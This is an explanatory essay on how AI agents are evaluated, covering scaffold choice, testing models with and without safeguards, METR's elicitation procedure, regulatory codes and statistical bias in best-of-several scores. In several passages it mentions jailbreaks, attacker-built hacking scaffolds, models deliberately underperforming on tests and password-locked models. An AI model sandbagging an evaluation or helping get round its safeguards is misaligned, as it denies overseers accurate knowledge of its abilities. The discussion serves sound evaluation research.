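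The usual answer is to let someone else run the test, preferably on tasks the developer hasn't seen. HAL checked Carlini's results before accepting them. Nadgir and colleagues also tried Codex on 19 further tasks, most from fields that CORE-Bench had not covered, such as engineering and physics. GPT-5.4 scored 89.5% on these tasks, compared with 94.9% on the main set at the same setting. The comparison is rough with so few tasks, but it gives no sign that OpenAI had fitted Codex to the original papers. Independent testing can't remove the commercial advantage, which is a reason to run the model in at least one other scaffold too.

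A production scaffold is also designed for a user who answers questions, but assessments usually run without one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions that GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. A product that stops to ask a sensible question may fail a test because of behavior its customers want.

Assessors can partly address this by telling the agent to work alone until it has finished. That changes the product slightly, but less than replacing it would. The problem may also be smaller than it sounds for some kinds of work. In an experiment by Nadgir and colleagues, five people with experience in the field used Codex to reproduce results from scientific papers. The instructions told the agent to ask for help if it was still stuck after two or three attempts. In 19 of 25 sessions, the agent did all the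 work alone once the person had started it. In the other six, people made suggestions, clarified the task or redirected an agent that had gone wrong, and an unattended test would have recorded some of these sessions as failures. If customers normally give that kind of help, the unattended score underestimates what they will achieve.

### Ability before and after safeguards

Testing for dangerous capabilities raises a further problem because a shipped agent includes safeguards. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and may add filters that block requests or replies. Both safeguards lower the score on a test of hacking, for example, by design.

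Suppose a shipped agent faces 100 hacking tasks, refuses 70 and solves 18 of the other 30. Its score of 18% fairly describes what a user gets by simply asking, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. The agent solved 60% of the tasks it attempted, but the assessor can't assume it would have solved the same share of the tasks it refused, because those may be harder or easier.

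Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should therefore publish two results. The first comes from a version of the model that refuses nothing, often called a "helpful-only" model. It estimates how much harm someone could do after stealing the model, removing its refusals by fine-tuning, or finding a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that gets around safeguards). The second result comes from the version the public uses, and indicates how well the safeguards work. The two together lead to different decisions:

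| | Shipped version reliably refuses | Shipped version often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous ability without safeguards** | Probably safe to release, even as a model anyone can download | May be safe to release, but the developer needs better safeguards before it builds a stronger model |
| **Dangerous ability without safeguards** | May be safe to offer through the developer's own servers, if thieves can't get the model | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

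Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models from 2024. They had no helpful-only versions of the models, so they estimated ability with multiple-choice chemistry questions that the models almost never refused. They then rewrote some of these as 39 openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. The test is small and the models are old, but it illustrates how reporting only one measure can mislead. Readers who saw only the ability scores would have thought the two models equally worrying, and those who saw only the refusal rates would not have learned how much chemistry o1 knew.

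Bowen and colleagues argue that to plan ahead, a company needs to know both how often a model refuses and what it can do without safeguards. Some people object that refusals don't matter yet if the model can't do anything dangerous without safeguards, and that hidden ability doesn't matter if the model always refuses. Bowen and colleagues reply that refusal rates on a harmless model show whether the safeguards will be ready for a dangerous one, and that the ability of a well-guarded model determines how carefully the company has to protect it from theft. The second reason is stronger, because refusals give no protection once a thief has the model and can retrain it.

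Assessors can't get the first result just by swapping the production scaffold for a simpler one. Refusals that come from training stay with the model in any scaffold, as UK AISI found when one of the nine models it tested kept apologising instead of hacking. Filters on the developer's servers may stay in place too. Unless the developer has published the model, only it can supply a version without these safeguards. Bowen and colleagues reviewed company reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested the model both with and without safeguards, and that outside assessors mostly had access only to the shipped version. They want the law to give government testers access to both.

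An assessor with a helpful-only model could still run it in the production scaffold, which would keep the tools and memory that the model trained with. The result would be closer to what an attacker could achieve. Bowen and colleagues advise treating it as a lower bound and allowing a safety margin, because an attacker may find better prompts or build a better scaffold than the developer's.

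## The case for the strongest known elicitation

An attacker can pick whichever scaffold works best. So if a government wants to know whether anyone could use a model to break into a power company's network, it needs to know how the model performs in the best scaffold a capable attacker could use. A score from a minimal or production scaffold is enough only if the attacker has nothing better.

The argument fits in one line. Let S be the set of scaffolds an attacker could find or build:

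capability within his reach = the highest score the model gets in any scaffold in S

A test with any one scaffold gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Suppose a model completes 12% of a set of intrusion tasks in a minimal scaffold, 20% in the production scaffold, and 46% in a specialised scaffold that a few skilled criminals could write in a month. Those criminals could get the model to complete at least 46% of the tasks, even if the 12% may be a fair figure for comparing it with other models.

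The same line limits the argument. If nobody but the developer's own engineers could have built the 46% scaffold, it isn't in S, and the assessor would overstate the danger by using it. The choice of scaffold therefore depends heavily on how skilled the assessor thinks the attacker is.

METR adds that a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in a safety test but keeps most of the underlying ability. Assessors who actively try to bring out that ability are harder to fool in this way.

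### METR's procedure, step by step

Nobody can try every scaffold, so METR's 2024 guidelines allow assessors to estimate the effect of some improvements without implementing them. The following example uses a hypothetical assessor with 60 intrusion tasks, 20 for development and 40 for the final test.

The assessor starts with basic elicitation, which means turning the model into a competent agent. He fine-tunes the model at least a little for following instructions and using tools, and gives it the best scaffold available. At a minimum, the model must be able to reason step by step, use a command line, and handle tasks too long for its context window. METR supplies some baseline scaffolds but expects AI companies to have much better ones. If the assessor has several versions of the model or scaffold, he uses the one that performs best.

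He then runs the agent on the 20 development tasks, which don't count towards the result, and sorts the failures into spurious ones, real ones and tradeoffs. If the agent stops to wait for someone to approve its plan when nobody is there, the failure is spurious. If it misjudges how many tokens an approach will take, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the failure is real. If it checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, the failure is a tradeoff, because telling it to hurry would cause careless mistakes on other tasks.

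An agent's bad habit can be hard to classify as spurious or real. METR counts it as spurious if an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct it, GPT-4 could learn to recognise it, and it keeps recurring in the same direction. By these criteria, always giving up too early is a spurious problem, while making estimates that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low is a real one.

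The assessor fixes what he can, runs the development tasks again, and repeats. He may stop when no spurious failures are left and he has dealt with every major type of failure. He may also stop after dealing with the five most important types, if new ones keep appearing. For tradeoffs, he can make a reasonable attempt to fix them and accept whatever remains, or he can decide before the final test to excuse a given type altogether.

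Only then does he run the 40 test tasks, which he has kept out of all this tinkering. He scores the failures as follows:

| Failure on the test set | How the assessor treats it |
|---|---|
| Spurious | Fixes it and reruns the task, corrects it and lets the run continue, or counts the run as a success |
| Tradeoff of a type he decided to excuse | The same |
| Any other tradeoff | Counts it as a failure |
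| Real | Counts it as a failure |

Suppose the agent completes 14 of the 40 tasks, and its 26 failures are 4 spurious ones, 6 tradeoffs and 16 real ones. The raw score is 35%. It rises to 45% if the assessor counts the spurious failures as successes, and to 60% if the assessor also excuses the tradeoffs. The sorting can therefore change the score by 25 points, and two honest assessors might well sort the failures differently.

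Whether to accept a scaffold that does better on some targets but worse on others should probably depend on the threat. An attacker with a single target can adjust his scaffold to that target and doesn't care whether it would work elsewhere, which is a reason to accept the tradeoff. Someone who wants an agent to attack thousands of different systems unattended can't adjust the scaffold to each one.

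METR includes several checks on the assessor's discretion. The assessor writes down why the agent failed on each task, so that an outsider can compare his explanations with the records. If his reruns and exclusions significantly lower the score, METR treats that as evidence that someone is gaming the test. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that he has fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. Erratic results, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, may mean that the task is ambiguous or that the agent sometimes crashes.

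METR also suggests testing the whole procedure on a password-locked model, one trained to perform badly unless its prompt contains a secret password. The procedure should give about the same score with or without the password. If the score is much lower without it, the procedure has failed to bring out an ability the model is known to have.

Finally, the assessors sign a declaration that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. They don't have to show that no such improvement exists. METR accepts that another team might try 100 strategies and find one that produces a large gain within a week.

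That limit makes it possible to sign the declaration honestly, but the declaration can still be badly wrong. The HAL team, for example, didn't know how much better Opus 4.5 would do on CORE-Bench in Claude Code until Nicholas Carlini tried it. METR would like another team to attempt a large improvement after the assessment, which is more or less what Carlini did. A declaration deserves much more trust if another team has seriously tried to find such an improvement and failed.

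### Matching the effort to the attacker

UK AISI spent two months developing its protocol, a checklist to make elicitation experiments more consistent across its teams, which study risks including hacking, autonomous systems and criminal misuse. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, and keep information about the test out of the material they use for tuning. They report both failed and successful experiments so that colleagues don't repeat them. The checklist also covers how to write prompts and build scaffolds, though the institute expects its advice on the more intuitive parts to keep changing.

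The institute's distinctions between attackers, by skill, knowledge and computing power, give the assessor a way to decide which scaffolds belong in S. The table is an illustration of how he might do it for hacking:

| Attacker | What he has | A matching test |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | A subscription, free software from the internet, little technical knowledge | The shipped product, with many rewordings of each request |
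| Criminal group | A good programmer, some hacking experience, a moderate budget | A custom scaffold with hacking tools and known ways around refusals |
| State hacking unit | Specialists, a great deal of computing power, perhaps a stolen copy of the model | A fine-tuned version that refuses nothing, with several agents working together |

One score can't describe what all three attackers can do. A result from the last row would overstate the amateur's abilities, while a defence ministry would learn very little from a result in the first. The assessor still has to guess how skilled each attacker is, and the differences between the rows soon shrink because amateurs can download what experts publish.

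Knowledge of the subject matters partly because it helps an attacker recognise a good answer. If an agent breaks into a system in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 succeeds is about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). The hacker can see which attempt worked, so 72% is a fair estimate of what he can achieve. Someone who asks for 12 versions of a laboratory procedure may be unable to tell which is correct. For him, 10% may be the better estimate, unless he knows enough biology to pick out the good one. An assessor who reports the best of several attempts should explain how the attacker would know which one to use.

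### What rules and developers' policies require

In the European Union, the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which applies to the most capable models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), following the Code is optional, since companies may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission begins enforcement.

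Under Appendix 3.2, companies that sign the Code commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art. They have to minimise the risk of underestimating a model, including the risk that the model deliberately performs badly in a test. Scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning, prompts and extra computation are among the suggested means. At the least, a company must do two things:

- match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to the risk in question
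- match the conditions in which it expects people to use the model, for example with an equivalent scaffold or equivalent tools

This in effect requires both the strongest relevant elicitation and a scaffold close to the one used in production. A minimal scaffold would be enough only if neither attackers nor customers could do better. But the company writes the risk scenarios itself, so it has a lot of influence over how skilled the relevant attackers are assumed to be.

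Under Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's Code, testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and repeats, and engineers to help them find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate access and resources. These provisions apply to a company's full assessments, including the one before a model goes on the market. Companies can run lighter tests during development without following them.

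OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar commitment. OpenAI aims to approximate everything that the attacker in its threat model could extract, using the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the "best presently-available scaffolds". It adjusts the effort to the access attackers will have, so it would fine-tune a model before releasing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound because scaffolds keep improving.

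These commitments are demanding, but they let OpenAI decide who the attacker is and which scaffold is best. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, criticises that version for leaving out the details of the capability tests.

OpenAI kept the lower-bound principle in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a summary of its practices for regulators in Europe and California. It adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. That is sensible, since negative results are weak evidence. In the summary, published in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. By August it was rewriting that framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the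 wording on scaffolds may change.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the elements that developers' safety policies tend to share. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic substantially revised the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), centres on a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for external review. Anyone who quotes an elicitation rule from an older version should check that it still applies.

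NIST, the US standards institute, has a draft guide called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and describes the practices as voluntary. The draft covers scaffolds, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. NIST's term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". The network stresses that assessors should elicit the level of performance their question requires, which isn't always the upper limit of what a model can do.

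### What developers report

Companies publish reports known as system cards with their models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared the reports on eight models from 2025 with Appendix 3.2. Three of the reports describe elicitation:

| Model | Scaffold and tools | Attempts and computation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Resets and automatic summaries on one hacking test; a code editor and command line for hacking; agent scaffolds for biology and related fields | Flexible token limits for hacking; five attempts on some virology questions |
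| OpenAI's GPT-5 | Tools for hacking; scaffolds "where relevant" | Twelve attempts on hacking exercises |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Scaffolds for hacking, machine-learning research and tests of deception, with loops in which the model reviews its own work | 10 to 50 attempts at hacking; 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours in research |

The research budgets for Gemini come to about 32 hours whether they are split into many short attempts or fewer long ones, so Google DeepMind could compare the two at the same total length. That detail is useful, but much of the other information is hard to use. OpenAI doesn't specify which of its tests used custom scaffolds or special training, so a reader who sees a low score can't tell how hard the company tried to raise it. For all three models, the comparison lists scaffold features but gives no name or version that an outsider could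 look up.

The institute found no mention of elicitation for the other five models: Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These companies may have done elicitation they didn't report, and reports on newer models may be more detailed.

### Cost, access and motive

Trying many scaffolds multiplies the cost of a test. Testing five scaffolds would cost about $130,000 if each run cost as much as ARC Prize's most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra. Other tests are much cheaper. Running five scaffolds six times each would cost roughly $2,600 at the price of Opus 4.5's run on CORE-Bench in Claude Code. In cases like that, the skilled staff who read the records and improve the scaffold between runs cost far more than the computation.

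Outside assessors may lack both the money and the access needed for the strongest elicitation. Without the developer's help, they can't fine-tune a model whose weights are private or test a version without refusals. They can therefore imitate an attacker who uses the public product, but not one who has stolen the model.

Developers are best placed to find the strongest scaffold because they have the access, but they may not want to find it when the test is about weapons or hacking. A high score on such a test may delay the release or force the company to pay for more safeguards, whereas a high programming score helps it advertise the model. The outside evaluations in the EU Code help with this problem, as long as the evaluators get the access and time that the Code provides for.

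### Why the best of five scores is too high

Strong elicitation also creates a statistical problem. If an assessor tries several scaffolds and reports the highest score, that score will tend to be too high, even if he does everything else correctly.

Suppose a model's true success rate is 60% in each of five scaffolds, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. An assessor might measure 57%, 59%, 60%, 62% and 64%, and report 64%, even though that scaffold was only luckier than the others. At least one of the five measurements will be above the true rate 31 times out of 32 (1 − ½⁵), so the highest score is nearly always too high.

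The average overstatement is the expected value of the largest of five independent errors. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, that value is about 1.163. With errors of 3 points, it is 3 × 1.163, or about 3.5 points. It grows with the number of scaffolds:

| Equally good scaffolds tried | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points |
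| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 7.5 points |

The overstatement may be smaller than these figures. If one scaffold is really 10 points better than the others, it will nearly always get the top score, and the overstatement almost disappears. The errors may also be partly shared, because all five scaffolds face the same tasks and an unusually easy set raises all their scores. If half of the error variance is shared, the overstatement falls from 3.5 points to about 2.5.

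In another respect the example is optimistic, because an error as small as 3 points at a success rate of 60% requires about 270 tasks with one run each. On a test with 45 tasks, like CORE-Bench, the error is over 7 points. If the errors were independent, the highest-scoring of five equally good scaffolds would then look about 8.5 points better than it is.

The remedy is to run the winning scaffold again on fresh tasks. The luck that helped it win on the old tasks doesn't carry over, so the new score is right on average. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science regards tuning on the final test tasks as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups: two to five tasks for experimenting by hand, 70 to 80% for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final result.

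Holding back tasks for a final score makes that score noisy when the test is small. If the assessor has 100 tasks and keeps 25 for the end, the final score has an error of about 10 points, which is a lot of noise to accept for removing a modest bias. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Unlike the network, METR uses fewer practice tasks than final ones in its time-horizon work. That seems better for an assessor who is only choosing among a few existing scaffolds, but someone writing a new scaffold from scratch needs more practice tasks.

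The fresh tasks can also be used only once. If the assessor dislikes the result, changes the scaffold and reruns them, they become development tasks.

An assessor who would rather overestimate a dangerous ability than miss it still does better to measure without the bias and then add an explicit safety margin. If he accepts the overstatement instead, its size will depend on how many scaffolds he happened to try and how few tasks he had. A model tested with 20 scaffolds would look more dangerous than an equally capable one tested with two.

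A held-out test set doesn't protect against every kind of overfitting. Suppose all 60 intrusion tasks come from hacking competitions, where an agent succeeds by finding a hidden flag. A scaffold that is good at looking for flags will also do well on the 40 held-out tasks, but it may be of little use against a real company. The assessor needs a different kind of task to detect this.

### Whether to publish a strong scaffold

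An assessor who has built an unusually good hacking scaffold must decide whether to publish it. If he does, other researchers can repeat the test, check the code for hints fitted to the tasks, and use the same scaffold on the next model. Companies could use it to search their own networks for weaknesses. But an amateur who could not have written the scaffold could use it too. Publication adds it to the amateur's S, which makes the assessor's estimate of what amateurs can do out of date. The state hacking unit gains less, because it could probably have built something similar.

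If assessors keep the scaffold secret, readers can't check it for advice tailored to the test, just as they can't check Claude Code's hidden parts. Other assessors, working with weaker scaffolds, may get a lower score for a later model and wrongly conclude that it is safer.

OpenAI may redact or summarise its published results to protect safety or intellectual property, and Anthropic's policy also allows redactions. Safety is a good reason to withhold a working attack tool, and a stronger one than commercial advantage, but an outsider who sees only a gap in the report can't tell which reason explains it.

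Publishing a general-purpose scaffold carries little risk, because Codex and OpenCode are already public and an attacker can start from either. The risk is serious when the scaffold contains specialised methods of attack. In that case the assessor could share the code in confidence with government testers and a few other assessors. UK AISI wants assessors to have common tools and places to exchange methods responsibly, and these could be used for such sharing. The assessor could still tell the public which types of tools the agent had, its token budget, how many scaffolds were tried, and how the best one did on fresh tasks. Even this would help an attacker a little, by showing that a certain kind of scaffold is worth building, but the attacker would still have to build it.

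## The case for reporting several scaffolds side by side

An assessor can also run each model in several scaffolds and publish all the scores. People who favour this approach think no single scaffold is the right one. They also think a score measures the model and scaffold together, so assessors should report results for each pair.

Zhang and colleagues make this argument for long tasks, in which an agent takes many steps and has to recover from errors. A failure at step 30 may have as much to do with the scaffold as with the model, yet leaderboards usually list the result under the model's name alone. This can mislead people who read the score as a fact about the model or as a sign of the field's progress, though not a customer who will use the same scaffold.

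Zhang and colleagues accept two ways of comparing models. Assessors can run every model in one named scaffold, which gives a clear ranking for that scaffold only, or run every model in each of several scaffolds and report how the scores vary. A researcher who asks which of two models is better has to separate the models from their scaffolds somehow. Some people object that this separation is artificial, since nobody uses a model without a scaffold, but Zhang and colleagues agree only as far as products are concerned.

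*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliably benchmarks rank models and model-scaffold pairs, using about 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. It measures reliability as the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences. This share was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark for rankings of model-scaffold pairs, but ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models, which have to hold up in other scaffolds as well.

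### A two-by-two example

Suppose an assessor tests two models in a minimal scaffold and in their developers' production scaffolds:

| | Minimal scaffold | Production scaffold | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Model B | 50% | 55% | 52.5% |
| Scaffold average | 45% | 62.5% | 53.75% |

Model B leads by 10 points in the minimal scaffold, but model A leads by 15 in the production scaffolds. Researchers have seen such reversals in real tests. Mixing the columns makes the comparison worse, because either model leads when its production score is compared with the other's minimal score, A by 20 points and B by 15.

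The scores can be split into parts. Model A averages 1.25 points above the overall average of 53.75, and the production scaffolds average 8.75 points above it. If the two effects simply added up, A would score 53.75 + 1.25 + 8.75 = 63.75 in its production scaffold. It actually scores 70, which leaves 6.25 points unexplained. This remainder is called the interaction:

interaction = score − (overall average + model effect + scaffold effect)

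The other three remainders are also 6.25 points in size: −6.25 for A in the minimal scaffold, +6.25 for B in the minimal scaffold, and −6.25 for B in its production scaffold. In a two-by-two table, the models' ranking reverses between scaffolds exactly when the interaction is larger than the model effect, and here it is five times as large.

A standard correction for the scaffold wouldn't help. Production scaffolds add 17.5 points on average, so an assessor who had only the production scores might subtract 17.5 from each. That would give A 52.5% and B 37.5%, although their actual scores with the minimal scaffold are 40% and 50%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that no fixed correction for the scaffold would recover a ranking of the models from public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues.

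Zhang and colleagues also recommend some summary figures, including the variance of each model's scores across scaffolds, averaged over the models and divided by the equivalent variance across models. In the example, that is 115.6 divided by 40.6, or about 2.8. But Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that both variances include the interaction. Without it, the variances would be 76.6 and 1.6, and the ratio would be 49. It is clearer to report the interaction separately, as Wang and colleagues do, along with the variation between repeated runs.

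Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which scaffolds the assessor happened to include. Adding a second minimal scaffold with the same scores as the first would lower A's average to 50% and B's to 51.7%, so B would overtake A. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure the difference between scaffolds or how to sample them.

Averages can also hide large effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how safely models respond, the scaffold's average effect explained only 0.5% of the variation in results. But the choice of scaffold changed one model's score on one benchmark by as much as 47.5 points. An assessor should therefore publish each model's score on each benchmark under each scaffold.

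### What to disclose

Existing records are often too poor to build such a table from afterwards. Liu and colleagues found that only 61 of 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified carried a single usable model label, and they had to infer the scaffold from the submission's name. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes pairs of papers that report results on the same benchmark with different scaffolds, without specifying which ones. Cost was the item the twelve papers reported worst.

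Zhang and colleagues want every submission to include a "Harness Card" with seven parts. The examples below come from the most elaborate scaffold in their own experiment:

| Part | What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, with its step and time limits | A sealed-off container, 50 steps, 120 seconds per step |
| Tools | The tools, their descriptions and the format of errors | Only tools relevant to the task, with short descriptions |
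| Context | Limits on the prompt, summaries and memory | 32,000 tokens; summaries of old steps; a search that brings back five relevant ones |
| Scheduling | The loop, retries and stopping rules | Three tries after a tool failure; a return to an earlier state if needed |
| Observability | What the scaffold logs | A full record of each run |
| Verification | How the scaffold checks the work | A self-check at every step and detection of repeated actions |
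| Governance | Permissions and human approval | A list of permitted tools |

The card has no entry for the wording of the general instructions. Assessors should publish that too, because UK AISI suspected that some of its models would have called their tools more reliably with different wording.

Some scaffolds also change while they run. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes recording what the developer released, which parts may change, the starting settings, any important changes during the run, and the final settings and outcome. It notes that companies may regard these details as trade secrets, which would leave gaps in the record for a product such as Claude Code.

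### Choosing the panel

A small panel could contain three scaffolds, plus a fourth for tests of dangerous capabilities:

- A minimal scaffold, which the assessor keeps from year to year.
- Each developer's production scaffold, with its version number.
- An independent scaffold that runs all the models, such as OpenCode.
- The strongest scaffold that the relevant attacker could find or build.

In the two-by-two example, A and B have different production scaffolds, so their results don't show whether A gained 30 points because it responds well to extra features or because its developer wrote a better program. Running both models in the same full-featured independent scaffold would help to distinguish these explanations.

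Reporting several scaffolds also tests whether a model's skill depends on the scaffold it trained in. In *DCAS* (2026), a study of agents that use a command line, every fine-tuned model did worse in at least one scaffold it hadn't trained with. *DCAS* recommends that developers publish scores from several scaffolds, including at least one from outside the training, and mentions that the report on Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-Next already gives several.

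Assessors who can run only one extra scaffold should still do so. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches and reading files, and argues that even one alternative can show whether a headline score is fragile. The study also illustrates a problem with comparing scaffolds that have different tools. ReAct had a web browser where the other two had a search tool, and it had no text editor, so a difference between ReAct and the others could come from the tools or from the way the scaffold organised the work.

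The assessor also has to decide what to hold constant across scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues say the stopping rules should be the same, but a production scaffold has its own stopping rules, and changing them changes the product. Wang and colleagues used a more practical method, running each scaffold largely as its developers released it while keeping the tasks, model version, context window and one-hour time limit the same.

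Each pair of model and scaffold needs more than one run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model's score on customer-service tasks rose from 73.3% to 86.7% on a rerun with identical settings. With only one run per scaffold, an assessor could easily have mistaken that change for an effect of the scaffold. Someone also has to check every scaffold for faults. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* had to exclude one of its customer-service scaffolds after an automated search of the run records found leaked test data.

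### Stating the results

For the two invented models, a summary above the full table might look like this, with invented costs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal score | 40% | 50% |
| Best score | 70% (production) | 55% (production) |
| Spread | 30 points | 5 points |
| Cost per solved task, minimal scaffold | $1.50 | $1.00 |
| Cost per solved task, best scaffold | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| Token budget per task | 2 million | 2 million |

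The spread is the highest score minus the lowest, and some of it is noise. If the test has 200 tasks and each pair gets one run, two equally good scaffolds will differ by about 4 points on average, assuming independent errors. B's 5-point spread is therefore very weak evidence that the scaffold matters for B, but A's 30-point spread is far too large to be noise.

The summary should include token use because scaffolds with similar scores can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, by Vats and Golev, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. The token budget should cover every call to the model, including calls that write summaries or rate proposed actions. Otherwise,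 a scaffold that makes many such calls gets extra computation that the summary doesn't show.

Reporting how often the agent gave an answer at all is also useful. Wang and colleagues tested five models in five scaffolds on medical tasks. For two of the four task types, they compared the scaffolds' scores on only the questions that the model had answered in every scaffold. In eight of ten comparisons, these scores differed by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by as much as 54 points. A low score in one scaffold may therefore mean that the agent ran out of time, which is often easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

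Assessors could also report how many tasks the model solved in at least one scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five scaffolds on 300 software issues, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147, and the five together solved 184. Some of the extra 37 may be due to luck, because the model had five attempts at each issue instead of one. It would be fairer to compare the combined result with five runs of the best scaffold.

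### Objections

The most practical objection to using a panel of scaffolds is cost. A panel would be too expensive for most assessors on a test like ARC-AGI-3, but Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds, twice each on 100 programming tasks, for about $216.

Assessors can also afford more scaffolds by using fewer tasks. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) found that keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved preserved rankings and cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70%. If the remaining tasks cost about as much each as the others, running them on three scaffolds would cost 0.9 to 1.7 times as much as running the full set on one. However, the method predicts rankings much better than scores, so an assessor who needs to know whether a model passes a fixed danger threshold shouldn't rely on it.

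Extra tasks may be a poor use of the money anyway if the aim is to rank models. Under the formula that Hardy and colleagues use, even an unlimited number of tasks can't raise the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark above this ceiling:

ceiling = model variance ÷ (model variance + interaction variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, reliability can reach at most 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.8 with four. Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would have raised reliability on the nine benchmarks by at most about 0.10.

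Another objection is that readers will quote the highest number whatever else the assessor publishes. This is a real risk, and a press comparison has already mixed up ARC Prize's two kinds of score. Developers can make it worse by trying twenty scaffolds and publishing only the three on which their model scores best. Zhang and colleagues doubt that disclosure alone would prevent this and leave open what would. Assessors can at least choose the scaffolds before they see any results, report the minimal and best scores in the same sentence, and name the scaffold behind each. Careless readers will still quote only the best score, but others will be able to correct them.

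A regulator also can't tell from a panel which score to act on. Suppose a rule requires extra safeguards once a model completes 30% of a set of intrusion tasks, and the model scores 12%, 20% and 46% under three scaffolds. The developer will cite the first two scores, and its critics will cite the third. Official guidance doesn't yet settle such cases. The 2026 guide from NAAIMES, the international network for AI measurement, doesn't cover scaffold design or how to interpret results, and NIST says consistent evaluation practices are only beginning to emerge.

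A single score would hide this choice, because someone would still have picked the scaffold that produced it. The regulator should decide before the test which attackers the rule is meant to cover. The 46% score then counts if any of those attackers could find or build the scaffold that produced it. Three similar scaffolds that all score below 30% should not reassure the regulator much.

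## How far the choice of scaffold moves the result

Running every model in several scaffolds is worthwhile only if the scaffold changes the result. Researchers who kept the model fixed and swapped the scaffold have reported effects ranging from undetectable to almost 50 percentage points. Their results differ partly because they compared different kinds of scaffold, and partly because other things changed along with the scaffold.

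### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. It takes most of these measurements in ReAct or Triframe. People often suspect that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, since their developers have put so much work into them. In February 2026, METR published a direct test that compared Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with its earlier measurement in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with its earlier measurement in Triframe.

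Neither product had a clear advantage. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A bootstrap sample simulates rerunning the test with a different selection of tasks. The analyst draws tasks at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original. Some tasks then appear several times and others not at all. The analyst then calculates both scaffolds' results on this sample, notes which did better, and repeats the procedure thousands of times.

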